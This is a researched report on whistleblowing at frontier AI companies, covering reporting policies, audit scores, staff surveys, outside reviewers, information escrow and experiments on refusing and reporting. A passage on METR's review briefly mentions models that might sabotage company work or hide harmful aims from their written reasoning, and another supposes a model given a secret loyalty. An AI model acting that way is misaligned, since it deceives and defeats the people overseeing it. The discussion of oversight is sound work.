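Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that sets out its safety tests and safeguards. A separate, unpublished internal policy covers violations of law and other company rules. For example, an engineer who found that managers had skipped a biological test could report it under the published policy if the framework required that test. Otherwise, the engineer would have to rely on the internal policy.

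Under the version of Anthropic's reporting policy that AIWI reviewed in December 2025, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company. The officer understands the framework and has the authority to act on a breach, but may also have approved the decision that the employee is complaining about. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a co-founder and is the chief executive's sister. An employee with a complaint about the company's leaders may reasonably want to report to someone less close to them.

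Anthropic updated the policy in February 2026, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, the company also runs an open forum for safety suggestions and an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services.

The 2024 version of the framework required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases. For its treatment of employees who file reports, the 2026 index gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 both for acknowledging reports within a week and for giving them feedback within three months. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks, but the index found no protection in the published policy for someone who goes to the press after official channels fail.

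### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's published code of conduct bans retaliation, but the company keeps its detailed whistleblowing policies private. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to a board member, an ethics officer or an independent third party, and could use an anonymous hotline. It said they would get an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and could go to a regulator if the company missed a deadline.

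These would be the best terms at any of the five US companies described here, but outsiders cannot check them. In 2026 Google reported no changes, yet the index gave it 0 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for feedback within three months, without explaining the difference. Google also said it broadly protects disclosures to outside parties, which in the question included journalists. OpenAI gave the same answer even though its published policy treats media leaks as misconduct, so Google's protection may also be narrower than its answer suggests.

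Meta's whistleblower policy is available to its staff but not to the public. By June 2026 the company was developing a separate procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework, which staff could use anonymously. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive an engineer's objection to a release that he or she had approved. The Future of Life Institute does not mention the board in its account of the procedure.

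xAI described the weakest arrangements of the five in 2025. Its private policy explicitly covered only violations of law, so the engineer's concern about a lawful release would have fallen outside it. Staff could report anonymously, but the policy specified no technical measures to hide their identity and set no deadlines for a response. It did protect reports to regulators. The answers may be out of date, because SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel took effect in January 2026 and xAI did not answer that year's survey.

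### Audits of the policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) reported that five of the six companies it examined had not published theirs. The exception was OpenAI, which had published a policy in October 2024 after a dispute over its secrecy terms. AIWI checked only whether outsiders could read the policy and any results, so the finding does not show that the other five treated whistleblowers worse.

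Anthropic published a partial whistleblowing policy in December 2025, which reduced the number of companies without a published policy to four of six. Those four, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had still not published their policies in full by June 2026. None of the six had published regular figures on how many reports it received, what it did about them or what happened to the people who made them.

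AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that OpenAI's new policy fully or partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the 2024 version, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The policy still gave people who report concerns no way to appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. AIWI also doubted that employees could enforce the ban on retaliation in court where no statute already protected them.

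The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items covering quality as well as openness. The items were based mainly on an international standard for whistleblowing systems, guidelines for businesses and the EU directive. The table gives the results for the five US companies.

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
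| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5 overall, while DeepSeek and Z.ai, two other Chinese companies, scored zero.

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. For example, OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it, and changing that one score to 10 would raise its overall score to about 5.6. The institute also gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a company with a good but secret system could score badly. But it gave credit for survey answers that outsiders could not verify. For instance, OpenAI scored 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, though AIWI found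 no commitment to one in OpenAI's policy.

The row for checks on whether the system works is nearly empty. Meta scored 2 there for training staff, and no company showed that it measured results or had an outsider certify its system. The institute's expert reviewers also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not handled whistleblowers in line with their policies.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, including whether they support a "speak-up culture". The overall scores, which mostly reflect other criteria, ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, the part that includes risk culture, was 20%. A company that copied its peers' best commitment for each governance criterion would have scored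 75%, so the low scores do not show that better commitments are impractical.

Safety frameworks are a poor guide to companies' policies on speaking up, because companies such as Google and Meta put their rules on retaliation in other documents. The frameworks' governance scores are more useful for showing whether employees could raise a concern with someone independent of the managers releasing a model. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most scored zero for having an executive risk officer. These scores are partly out of date because several companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have since revised their frameworks.

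All three audits come from organisations with similar aims. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, both signed AIWI's call for publication. That doesn't make their scores wrong. Nobody has yet published an audit based on real case files, which could show whether people who reported concerns got an answer and kept their jobs.

### Surveys of staff

Very few surveys of frontier AI company staff exist, and none of the published accounts described here gives a sample size or response rate. The most direct evidence comes from AIWI, which surveyed insiders and interviewed some of them. Most did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, which introduces an interview with AIWI's founder. Roughly half were not confident they could judge whether something they had seen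 was a serious concern.

Employees may be unaware of a policy partly through the company's fault and partly because they have never needed it. The second finding is harder to address by publishing documents, because staff who are unsure whether they have a concern won't report it, even through a safe channel.

One insider told AIWI that even asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable. *Call on AI Companies* reports that another expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating someone but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets duller projects and a less favorable review after raising a concern would struggle to prove that this was retaliation.

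Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* also cites anonymous surveys in which AI staff said they feared retaliation. These may well include AIWI's, so they may not be separate evidence. A 2026 doctoral project described in University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* attributes engineers' failure to act on ethical risks to workplace culture. The project covers AI engineers in general, many of whom face quite different risks and rewards from staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

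AIWI and Coventry University opened a new survey in 2026 to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. The core survey takes five minutes and is followed by an optional longer one. Respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI reaches staff through selected entry points and asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, to keep out impostors. It has promised a report.

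AIWI's survey should produce better evidence than quotations from interviews, but its sample is not random, and staff who know or trust AIWI are more likely to take part. The privacy terms could also worry a cautious employee, because AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in one place but elsewhere describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey to catch false responses.

A low response rate could leave the main question unanswered. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 200 respond and 120 of those fear retaliation. The reported figure would be 60%, but the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the other 1,800. A company could get a much higher response rate by surveying its own staff, although they might not trust it with honest answers. The Future of Life Institute proposes that companies publish an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree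 that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries for the nine companies mention no such survey.

### Ombudspersons and independent directors

Sending hotline reports to the legal department creates a conflict of interest. The National Whistleblower Center, in advice quoted by AIWI, warns that company lawyers must "act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". An ombudsperson is meant to avoid this conflict. In the usual corporate model, the ombudsperson is a neutral person outside the management chain who listens in confidence and explains the options. If several people describe the same problem, the ombudsperson can also warn senior leaders without naming anyone.

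The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta full marks on its "ombudsperson" item, but it defines an ombudsperson as a channel run by an outside service provider. A provider that passes messages to the Compliance team does much less than an ombudsperson.

The best objection to a real ombudsperson is that the role's confidentiality depends on having little power. An ombudsperson who can't investigate or order anything can listen to an engineer who is worried about a release, but can't delay the release. A private conversation also may not count as a report to the company, so an employee who later claims retaliation might have trouble showing that the company knew of the concern. The conversation may not stay confidential in court either. In 1997 a US federal appeals court refused to recognise a legal privilege for conversations with the ombudsman at McDonnell Douglas, an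 aircraft manufacturer.

If staff can report directly to independent directors, executives are less able to block complaints about their own decisions. In 2024 current and former AI company staff asked for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the channels listed in its policy do not include a director. Under that policy, the board's safety committee sees a safety concern only if somebody else passes it on.

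Unlike an ombudsperson, directors can stop a release, but they usually work part-time and know less about the models than staff do. A director who receives a technical warning would probably ask the executives about it, which could expose the reporter and would return the decision to the people the reporter was trying to avoid. Direct access to directors would work better if the committee had its own technical adviser and regularly asked about tests that nobody had complained about. Even then, directors chosen by the chief executive might not want to challenge the company's plans.

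### Outside reviewers and evaluators

When outsiders conduct confidential interviews, employees don't have to initiate contact to raise a concern. If reviewers routinely interview everyone on a team, management can't tell who raised a problem. Gladstone, a consultancy, played this role informally in preparing a 2024 report. One of the people who wrote it told TIME that they had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. The report quoted some of these researchers without naming them or their employers.

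METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has conducted more formal reviews. In 2025 it examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own staff's critique and written answers to questions, and let METR interview key employees. METR's questions exposed an internal misunderstanding about whether training might stop a model's written reasoning from revealing harmful aims. Anthropic said the work had sped up some changes in its practices, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*.

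This did not require a whistleblower, and perhaps there could not have been one if each employee thought that colleagues already understood the issue. METR then reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the four companies gave METR more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had involved.

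These reviews checked companies' claims about their models and were not intended to collect complaints from staff. Their main weakness as a reporting channel is that they need the company's permission. A company with something to hide could decline to take part or offer only loyal employees for interview. Reviewers who want to return next year may also soften their criticism. Choosing interviewees at random would make it harder for a company to offer only loyal employees, but the company could still refuse the review.

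Evaluators with employee-like access might have company accounts, read internal messages and test results, and talk to staff without an appointment. This access is meant to prevent a company from showing outsiders only the evidence that supports its case. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that outside testing of its latest model had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Testers also needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before the release. An evaluator with continuous access could have seen how the company was using the model before outside testing finished.

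The best objection is security, because every additional person with access to unreleased models could leak dangerous capabilities or trade secrets. The company could reduce this risk by letting evaluators read documents without copying them. But if evaluators work on company systems, the company can also record whom they talk to, and staff may be wary of that after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been a contact for an outside evaluator.

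### Advice services

Advice services are for employees who misjudge the danger they have seen or the protection they have. AIWI connects insiders with pro bono lawyers and offers grants for legal defence. It urges people to get advice before raising a serious concern, even inside the company, because their protection may depend on what they have already signed and said. For example, a lawyer might notice that the company's safety framework promised the missing test, in which case California law would protect the engineer's report.

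AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets an insider put anonymous questions to independent experts, whom the insider and AIWI choose together. The insider is not supposed to reveal confidential information. The service could help the half of respondents who doubted their own judgement, with little risk to the company.

Third Opinion's weakness is that the answer may depend on details missing from the question. An expert can explain why developers should test for biological risks, but may not be able to tell whether a particular model needs the test without seeing the previous results. Legal advice can guide an employee to existing protections but cannot create new ones. Advisers who campaign for whistleblowing may also encourage reporting too readily, although a lawyer who explains how weak the law is might well discourage it.

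### Information escrow

Information escrow is meant to help people who would report a problem together but are afraid to go first. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in 2012. An employee deposits a sealed report with a trusted third party, which releases it only if a set number of other people deposit matching reports. Callisto, a US nonprofit, has used the method to match reports that accuse the same person of sexual misconduct. Psst.org, which supports technology workers, offers a similar service in which lawyers look for connections between deposits.

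Suppose five people know about the missing biological test, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it openly. The chance of at least one report is 41%. If escrow feels safe enough that each has a 30% chance of depositing a report, and two deposits trigger release, the chance of release is 47%. With only two witnesses, the chance of an open report is 19% and the chance of release is 9%. So escrow works best for problems that many people can see. It could do harm if someone who would have reported openly makes a deposit and waits instead.

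The best argument against holding reports until another one matches is that a lone witness would never get a match. A single engineer who finds that an executive has given a model a secret loyalty may have the most important information in the company, yet their report would stay held. The system's operator could let people release their own reports at any time, or offer the most serious ones to a lawyer immediately.

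A manager could also abuse the system by depositing a plausible false report to find out whether anyone else has complained. The operator can reduce this risk by verifying depositors' identities and reporting any match to a lawyer instead of to them. Making a deposit may also breach the employee's contract. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, and a nonprofit that stores sealed reports is a third party, not a government authority. An employee could deposit only the subject of the concern and withhold the evidence, but vague reports are harder to match.

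## Laboratory experiments on refusing and reporting

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, told volunteers they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. An experimenter ordered each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The shocks were fake and the other man was acting. In the first experiment Milgram published, 26 of 40 men (65%) went up to 450 volts.

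### Obedience and who gives the order

In later versions of Milgram's experiment, about a fifth of the volunteers fully obeyed when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. When two fellow volunteers, both actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, no volunteer continued to the end. Full obedience fell to 19 of 40 when the study moved from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

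The result with two experimenters may bear on AI companies. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, staff could resist the Pentagon by siding with their executives. Employees whose executives have already agreed to the government's request can't do this.

Later researchers have questioned the 65% figure. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that about 44% obeyed to the end. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only 56% of participants said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful. Perry and colleagues (2020) found that those who believed it were more likely to refuse. The 65% figure therefore probably overstates how many people will knowingly hurt a stranger on command.

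Ethics rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's experiment. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the victim first demands to be let out, and found that 70% of participants in the basic version were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) replaced the shocks with increasingly hostile comments. Most participants refused at some point, and 30% followed the orders to the end.

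Psychologists also disagree about why people obey. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed in the research and wanted to help it succeed. They point out that in Burger's study nobody continued after the experimenter told them they had no choice. But the experimenter used that line only on people who had already resisted three milder prompts, which weakens this evidence. If Haslam and Reicher are right, people can obey out of loyalty to a mission, without any threat. An engineer who thinks their company is making AI safe might then agree to skip a test that they would refuse to skip for a company they despised.

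### Obeying, refusing or reporting

Milgram's volunteers could only continue or stop, but a 2012 study by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange also let people report the experimenter. At VU University Amsterdam, a stern experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, about a sensory deprivation study in Rome whose participants had panicked and, in some cases, hallucinated. He said he wanted to repeat it on students, and asked each student to write a message persuading friends to take part. The message had to use words such as "exciting" and "superb" and could not mention the bad effects. Each student wrote alone in a room with a mailbox and forms for anonymously reporting the study to a research committee.

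Of the 149 students, 76.5% wrote the message and reported nothing, 14.1% refused without reporting, and 9.4% reported the study. A separate group of 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they would do. Only 3.6% thought they would obey, while 31.9% expected to refuse and 64.5% to report. They were less optimistic about the average student, but still expected only 18.8% to obey. Part of the gap may exist because the committee's forms are harder to overlook in a written description than they were in the room.

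Nine of the 14 students who reported had written the message first. Of the 26 who refused to write it, only five also reported the study. The experimenter noticed that many of the others avoided conversation and eye contact after refusing and seemed to take no further interest in the mailbox. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who objects to a project could move to another team and consider the matter closed. Managers also can't assume that employees who carry out an order will keep quiet about it.

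The students faced no retaliation and could leave at any time without penalty, so better legal protection would have done little to change the behavior of the 114 who obeyed. Neither gender nor personality test results distinguished the 14 who reported from the rest, but that group is too small to rule out a difference.

### Rewards, fines and duties

The legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared legal incentives in *The incentives matrix* (2010), using survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees. Respondents imagined discovering fraud by their employer under different rules: protection from retaliation, a duty to report, a fine for silence, or a low or high reward. According to Schmolke and Utikal's summary in *Whistleblowing* (2016), the rules made little difference to people who already felt strongly that they should report. Those with weaker motivation were most willing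 to report when the reward or fine was high. The differences were fairly small. Like the students in Amsterdam, respondents thought they would report more often than other people.

Schmolke and Utikal studied the actual choices of 505 participants in groups of five. Everyone began with 100 points, each worth five euro cents. One member could take a selfish option that raised their own payment and a colleague's to 120 points, cut another's to 60 and left two unchanged. Three members learned of the choice and could spend six points to report it to the fifth, who could then fine the wrongdoer.

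Without any incentive, 33% were willing to report. When members were told they were obliged to report, with no penalty for silence, the share rose to 55%. A reward of 10 points raised it to 77% and one of 50 points to 89%, while fines of the same sizes raised it to 91% and 94%. After the reporting cost, the 10-point reward left a reporter just 20 cents better off.

Fines worked best in this experiment because the experimenters always knew who had kept quiet. Regulators usually don't know, so Schmolke and Utikal consider rewards more practical. A fine could also backfire at an AI company. An engineer who waited a month to report a skipped test would be admitting to a month of illegal silence, and so might never report it. A written duty to report costs a company almost nothing, but Schmolke and Utikal didn't test whether it still works when managers retaliate.

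How the misconduct affected people mattered as much as the incentives. With no reward or fine, 71% of members who lost money from the misconduct would report it, compared with 18% of unaffected members and 12% of those who gained. A 50-point reward raised the figure for those who gained to 78%, though each percentage comes from only 17 or 18 people. An employee whose shares rise in value when a model is released early is closest to the members who gained.

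### Who receives the report

A second experiment by Schmolke and Utikal, with 364 participants in groups of seven, varied how the misconduct affected the person receiving the report, whom they called the authority. The authority lost 40 points, gained 20 or was unaffected. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to a government that might suffer or benefit from what an AI company does.

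Authorities who had gained from the misconduct fined the wrongdoer about 8 points on average, although potential reporters expected them to impose about 45. Unaffected authorities imposed an average fine of about 62 points, and those who had lost imposed about 73. Among victims of the misconduct, 76% would report it to an authority who had also lost, 44% to an unaffected one and 41% to one who had gained. Only 12% to 29% of other participants would report it, whoever the authority was.

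A defence agency that wants a model quickly may benefit from a skipped test, at least until the model fails. An agency whose own staff would be hurt by the failure is more like the authority who lost money. If the results carried over, an agency could encourage some reports by making clear that defects harm it. But this would do little to persuade employees who profit from the early release, and those employees may know the most. The results are fragile because the 76% figure comes from fewer than 20 victims and the other two from about 35 each. They are fragile, too, because the authority was another participant with no legal duties. Nobody acted as a regulator, customer or partner, so the experiment can't show which of these would attract the most reports.

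In a survey experiment by Gao, Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing (2015), summarised by Schmolke and Utikal, respondents were more willing to report through an external channel than an internal one. This supports the use of outside hotline providers by companies such as Anthropic, although the respondents were only predicting their own behaviour.

### Money, public approval and loyalty

A reward might not encourage whistleblowing if employees fear that it would make them look greedy. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested this in *Motivating Whistleblowers* with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The participants formed "firms" of one manager and two employees, alongside six people who played the public. The manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings, which benefited the employees but cost each member of the public $1.

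Reporting the manager cost an employee $2.50. In half the conditions the employee also received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. In some conditions, members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's crime had cost them money. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| Condition | Public unaware of the harm | Public aware of the harm |
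|---|---|---|
| No reward, no public judgement | 19% | 23% |
| Reward only | 59% | 21% |
| Public judgement only | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and public judgement | 40% | 57% |

Rewards generally increased reporting, and the prospect of public judgement did not weaken their effect. Overall, public judgement reduced reporting when the public was unaware of the harm. When the public was aware, judgement increased reporting, but only if there was also a reward. Safety failures at AI companies often resemble the first case, because outsiders can't see a skipped test or easily understand why it matters. An engineer who reports such a failure may therefore expect to be seen as disloyal rather than brave.

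A reward had no effect when the public knew of the harm but could not judge the whistleblower. Butler and colleagues suggest that the money may have displaced a moral motive, but they had not predicted this. Each condition had only about 20 to 35 employees, so the result could also be due to chance.

The experiment also offers some evidence on loyalty. Before the main game, members of each firm solved problems together and shared the earnings. Employees whose team had done well compared with their own performance were less likely to report the manager, perhaps because they felt indebted to their colleagues. Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013) similarly found that participants prompted to value fairness were more willing to report than those prompted to value loyalty.

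Loyalty can also increase reporting when the employer is the victim. In Bryan Stikeleather's 2016 experiment on theft from an employer, better-paid workers reported more often. High pay at AI companies might therefore encourage staff to report a colleague who steals trade secrets, without making them any more willing to report the company itself.

### Protection and false reports

In *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an early version of an article published in 2020, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider examined whether protecting whistleblowers also encourages false reports. They recruited 600 participants in Hamburg for 30 rounds of a game with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could profit by breaking a rule at the bystander's expense. The employee always knew whether the employer had broken the rule, and could ask the prosecutor to investigate either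 way. Some employees were less productive than an available replacement, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported.

Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who reported them, but only 1% of those who kept quiet. These employers accepted less productive replacements to get rid of whistleblowers. Such retaliation makes protection valuable, but protection also gave less productive employees a way to keep their jobs. The table compares three of the rules the researchers tested.

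| Outcome | No protection | Any report protects | Protection only if an investigation confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who report real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees who report real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who make a false report | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who make a false report | 14% | 38% | 5% |
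| Reports that the prosecutor investigates | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Prosecutor's decisions that are mistaken | 31% | 41% | 23% |

Protection that was easy to get increased both true and false reports. Prosecutors then trusted reports less and investigated fewer, and misconduct did not fall. Protecting only employees whose reports led to an investigation had nearly the same effects as protecting everyone who reported. Protecting employees only if the investigation confirmed their reports prevented most false reports while keeping most true ones.

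Mechtenberg and colleagues therefore question laws that protect anyone who reports on a reasonable belief. Their experiment is a good argument against protecting every report automatically, but a weaker one against the reasonable belief standard. That standard doesn't protect deliberate lies, although the experiment assumes that nobody can prove a reporter was lying. The employees in the experiment were also never honestly uncertain. An engineer who sincerely and reasonably suspects that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may still be wrong, and a rule that protects only confirmed reports would leave that engineer unprotected.

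The researchers also tested a version in which investigations missed 30% of real misconduct. Employees reported almost as often as before, but the rate at which employers broke the rule rose from 20% to 32% among those with less productive staff and from 46% to 65% among the others. These differences were near the edge of statistical significance. Investigators of AI systems may well miss more than 30% of problems, particularly if the company never ran the test that would have revealed them.

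### The deniable survey

A deniable survey is meant to make a report itself less incriminating, whereas protection helps after the report is made. Staff answer a yes-or-no question on a computer, which records a random share of the "no" answers as "yes". Everyone knows this, so an employee recorded as answering "yes" can plausibly say that the computer changed the answer.

Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether a manager has pressed them to change a safety result. Ten answer "yes" and 90 answer "no", and the computer changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". It therefore records about 28 "yes" answers, of which only ten, or about 36%, are genuine. A manager who sees one employee's "yes" can't be confident that the employee complained.

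The company can still work out the overall rate. If r is the real share of "yes" answers and g is the share of "no" answers that the computer changes, the recorded share is r + g(1 − r). Solving for r gives

r = (recorded share − g) / (1 − g)

In the example, this is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10%.

The number of changed answers varies by chance, which makes the estimate less precise. With 100 employees and ten real complaints, the estimate would usually fall between about 1% and 19%. With 1,000 employees and the same complaint rate, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. Changing half of the "no" answers would protect employees better, since only 18% of the recorded complaints would be genuine. But with 100 employees, the estimate could then range from zero to about 29%. The method therefore suits a whole company better than a small safety team. It also estimates only the share of people who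 answer "yes", so it misses anyone still too frightened to do so.

An older method, called randomised response, leaves the random step to the employee. For example, employees might privately roll a die and answer "yes" if it shows a six, whatever the truth. But a nervous employee can roll a six and still answer "no". If everyone without a complaint does this, a "yes" is as incriminating as in an ordinary survey.

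*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) compared direct questions, randomised response and a deniable survey in laboratory experiments where informants had reason to fear retaliation. The deniable survey produced better information than direct questions. Randomised response also worked much better than theory predicted, but further experiments suggested that its advantage would fade as people learned from others' results. Some participants made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the estimates.

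The method has also worked with people who had real jobs to lose. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested it at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to the researchers' account on VoxDev, they surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about their supervisors, randomly assigning them to direct or deniable questions. The deniable questions raised reported physical harassment from 1.5% to about 6%, sexual harassment from 1.8% to about 7%, and threatening behaviour from 9.9% to about 14%.

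In a later summary of the study, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues report that neither building rapport with workers nor leaving out questions that identified their team increased reporting. A promise of confidentiality may therefore reassure workers less than a way of answering that can't be held against them. The researchers couldn't verify individual complaints, so some of the increase may come from false reports. Still, because the workers depended on the supervisors they were describing, the factory result is the best experimental evidence that fear keeps people from reporting problems at work.

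### From student samples to AI engineers

The laboratory participants risked very little. Reporting cost 30 cents in the German experiment on fines and rewards and $2.50 in California. Dismissal in Hamburg cost about €2.67 if that round counted towards payment. The engineer in the earlier decision model expected to lose $0.8 million from retaliation, about 320,000 times the cost of reporting in California. A reward that leaves a student 20 cents better off is therefore almost no evidence of how large a reward an engineer would need.

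The experiments are more useful for showing whether an influence encourages or discourages refusing and reporting, but even the direction may change when the stakes are higher. A duty to report might, by itself, have no effect on someone who could lose a visa. But engineers may care far more about a danger to thousands of people than students care about a stranger's lost points. Rates at AI companies could therefore be higher or lower than those in the laboratory.

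Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared hypothetical and real decisions to report among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The same factors mattered in both, but employees underestimated how strongly retaliation would affect them. AI company staff who say in a survey that they would report a serious danger may be sincere and still keep quiet when they face one.

Professionals may also behave differently from students because they know the work and can consult colleagues. In a 1966 hospital study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown doctor telephoned nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of 22 nurses were ready to give it when an observer stopped them. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar study with a familiar drug and let nurses talk to one another. Only two of 18 were ready to comply. Engineers who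 understand a test and can discuss it freely may find it easier to refuse an order to skip it. Secrecy rules that limit discussion among a project's staff would remove some of that advantage.

An AI company could collect better evidence by repeating the Bangladesh experiment with its own staff. If it had 2,000 employees, it could ask half of them directly whether a manager had pressed them to change or withhold a safety result, and ask the other half through a deniable survey. If the real rate were around 10%, the company could detect a difference of five percentage points between the groups. A much higher rate in the deniable survey would suggest that some staff had been afraid to answer the direct question truthfully.

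## Records from finance, aviation, nuclear power and defence

Researchers have used court files, hotline logs and career histories to follow thousands of employees who risked their jobs by reporting an employer. These records show what employees lost by reporting and which conditions encouraged them to report. Most leave out people who saw a problem and kept quiet, so they can't show how common silence is. Records from aviation, nuclear power and defence also show how engineers fared when the government depended on their work.

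### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought it to light. In 64 cases the company did so itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, industry regulators and the media for 13% each, auditors for about 10% and the SEC for 7%.

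Dyck and colleagues credit 17% of cases to employees, far below the 40% of fraud that Ganz and Koch credit to whistleblowers. The 40% resembles a figure that Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, takes from a survey of fraud examiners, which counted tips made to the organisation itself. Dyck and colleagues counted only whoever started the public scandal, so they credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called Enron's whistleblower. They may also have missed employees who secretly tipped off a journalist. The 17% therefore probably understates employees' contribution.

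Of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud, 10 hid their identity. Among the 17 whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or sharply changed their responsibilities. Many also said they had moved to another industry, and often to another town.

Rewards appeared to matter more than regulation. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and so qui tam suits are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Three employees whose suits settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, so the rewards did not seem to produce many false claims. By contrast, employees in regulated industries were not significantly more likely than others to expose a fraud.

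If the same held for AI companies, selling to the government would do more to expose fraud than being regulated by it. But 27 employees is a small sample for that conclusion, and healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards for whistleblowers. The finding is also limited to fraud, and an AI company can release a dangerous model without committing fraud.

### Rewards and the cost of reporting

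Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample, more than 5,000 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court rulings increased what whistleblowers could expect to win, but only in the districts each court covered. The study compared those districts with the rest of the country before and after each ruling, which comes close to an experiment because nobody could choose which districts the rulings affected.

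Higher rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits. In districts with higher rewards, the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, and slightly more suits ended in a settlement. This suggests that the extra money did not mainly attract weak claims, which the department would probably have dropped sooner. Employees were also just as likely as before to report internally first, although critics had predicted that they would go straight to the government. According to Chicago Booth Review, research by Heemin Lee suggests that state qui tam laws and the SEC's reward programme can also deter fraud.

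The 6.9% effect is modest compared with the laboratory results, where the share of people willing to report more than doubled when they were offered a few cents. But the rulings only improved an existing reward, while the experiments compared a reward with none.

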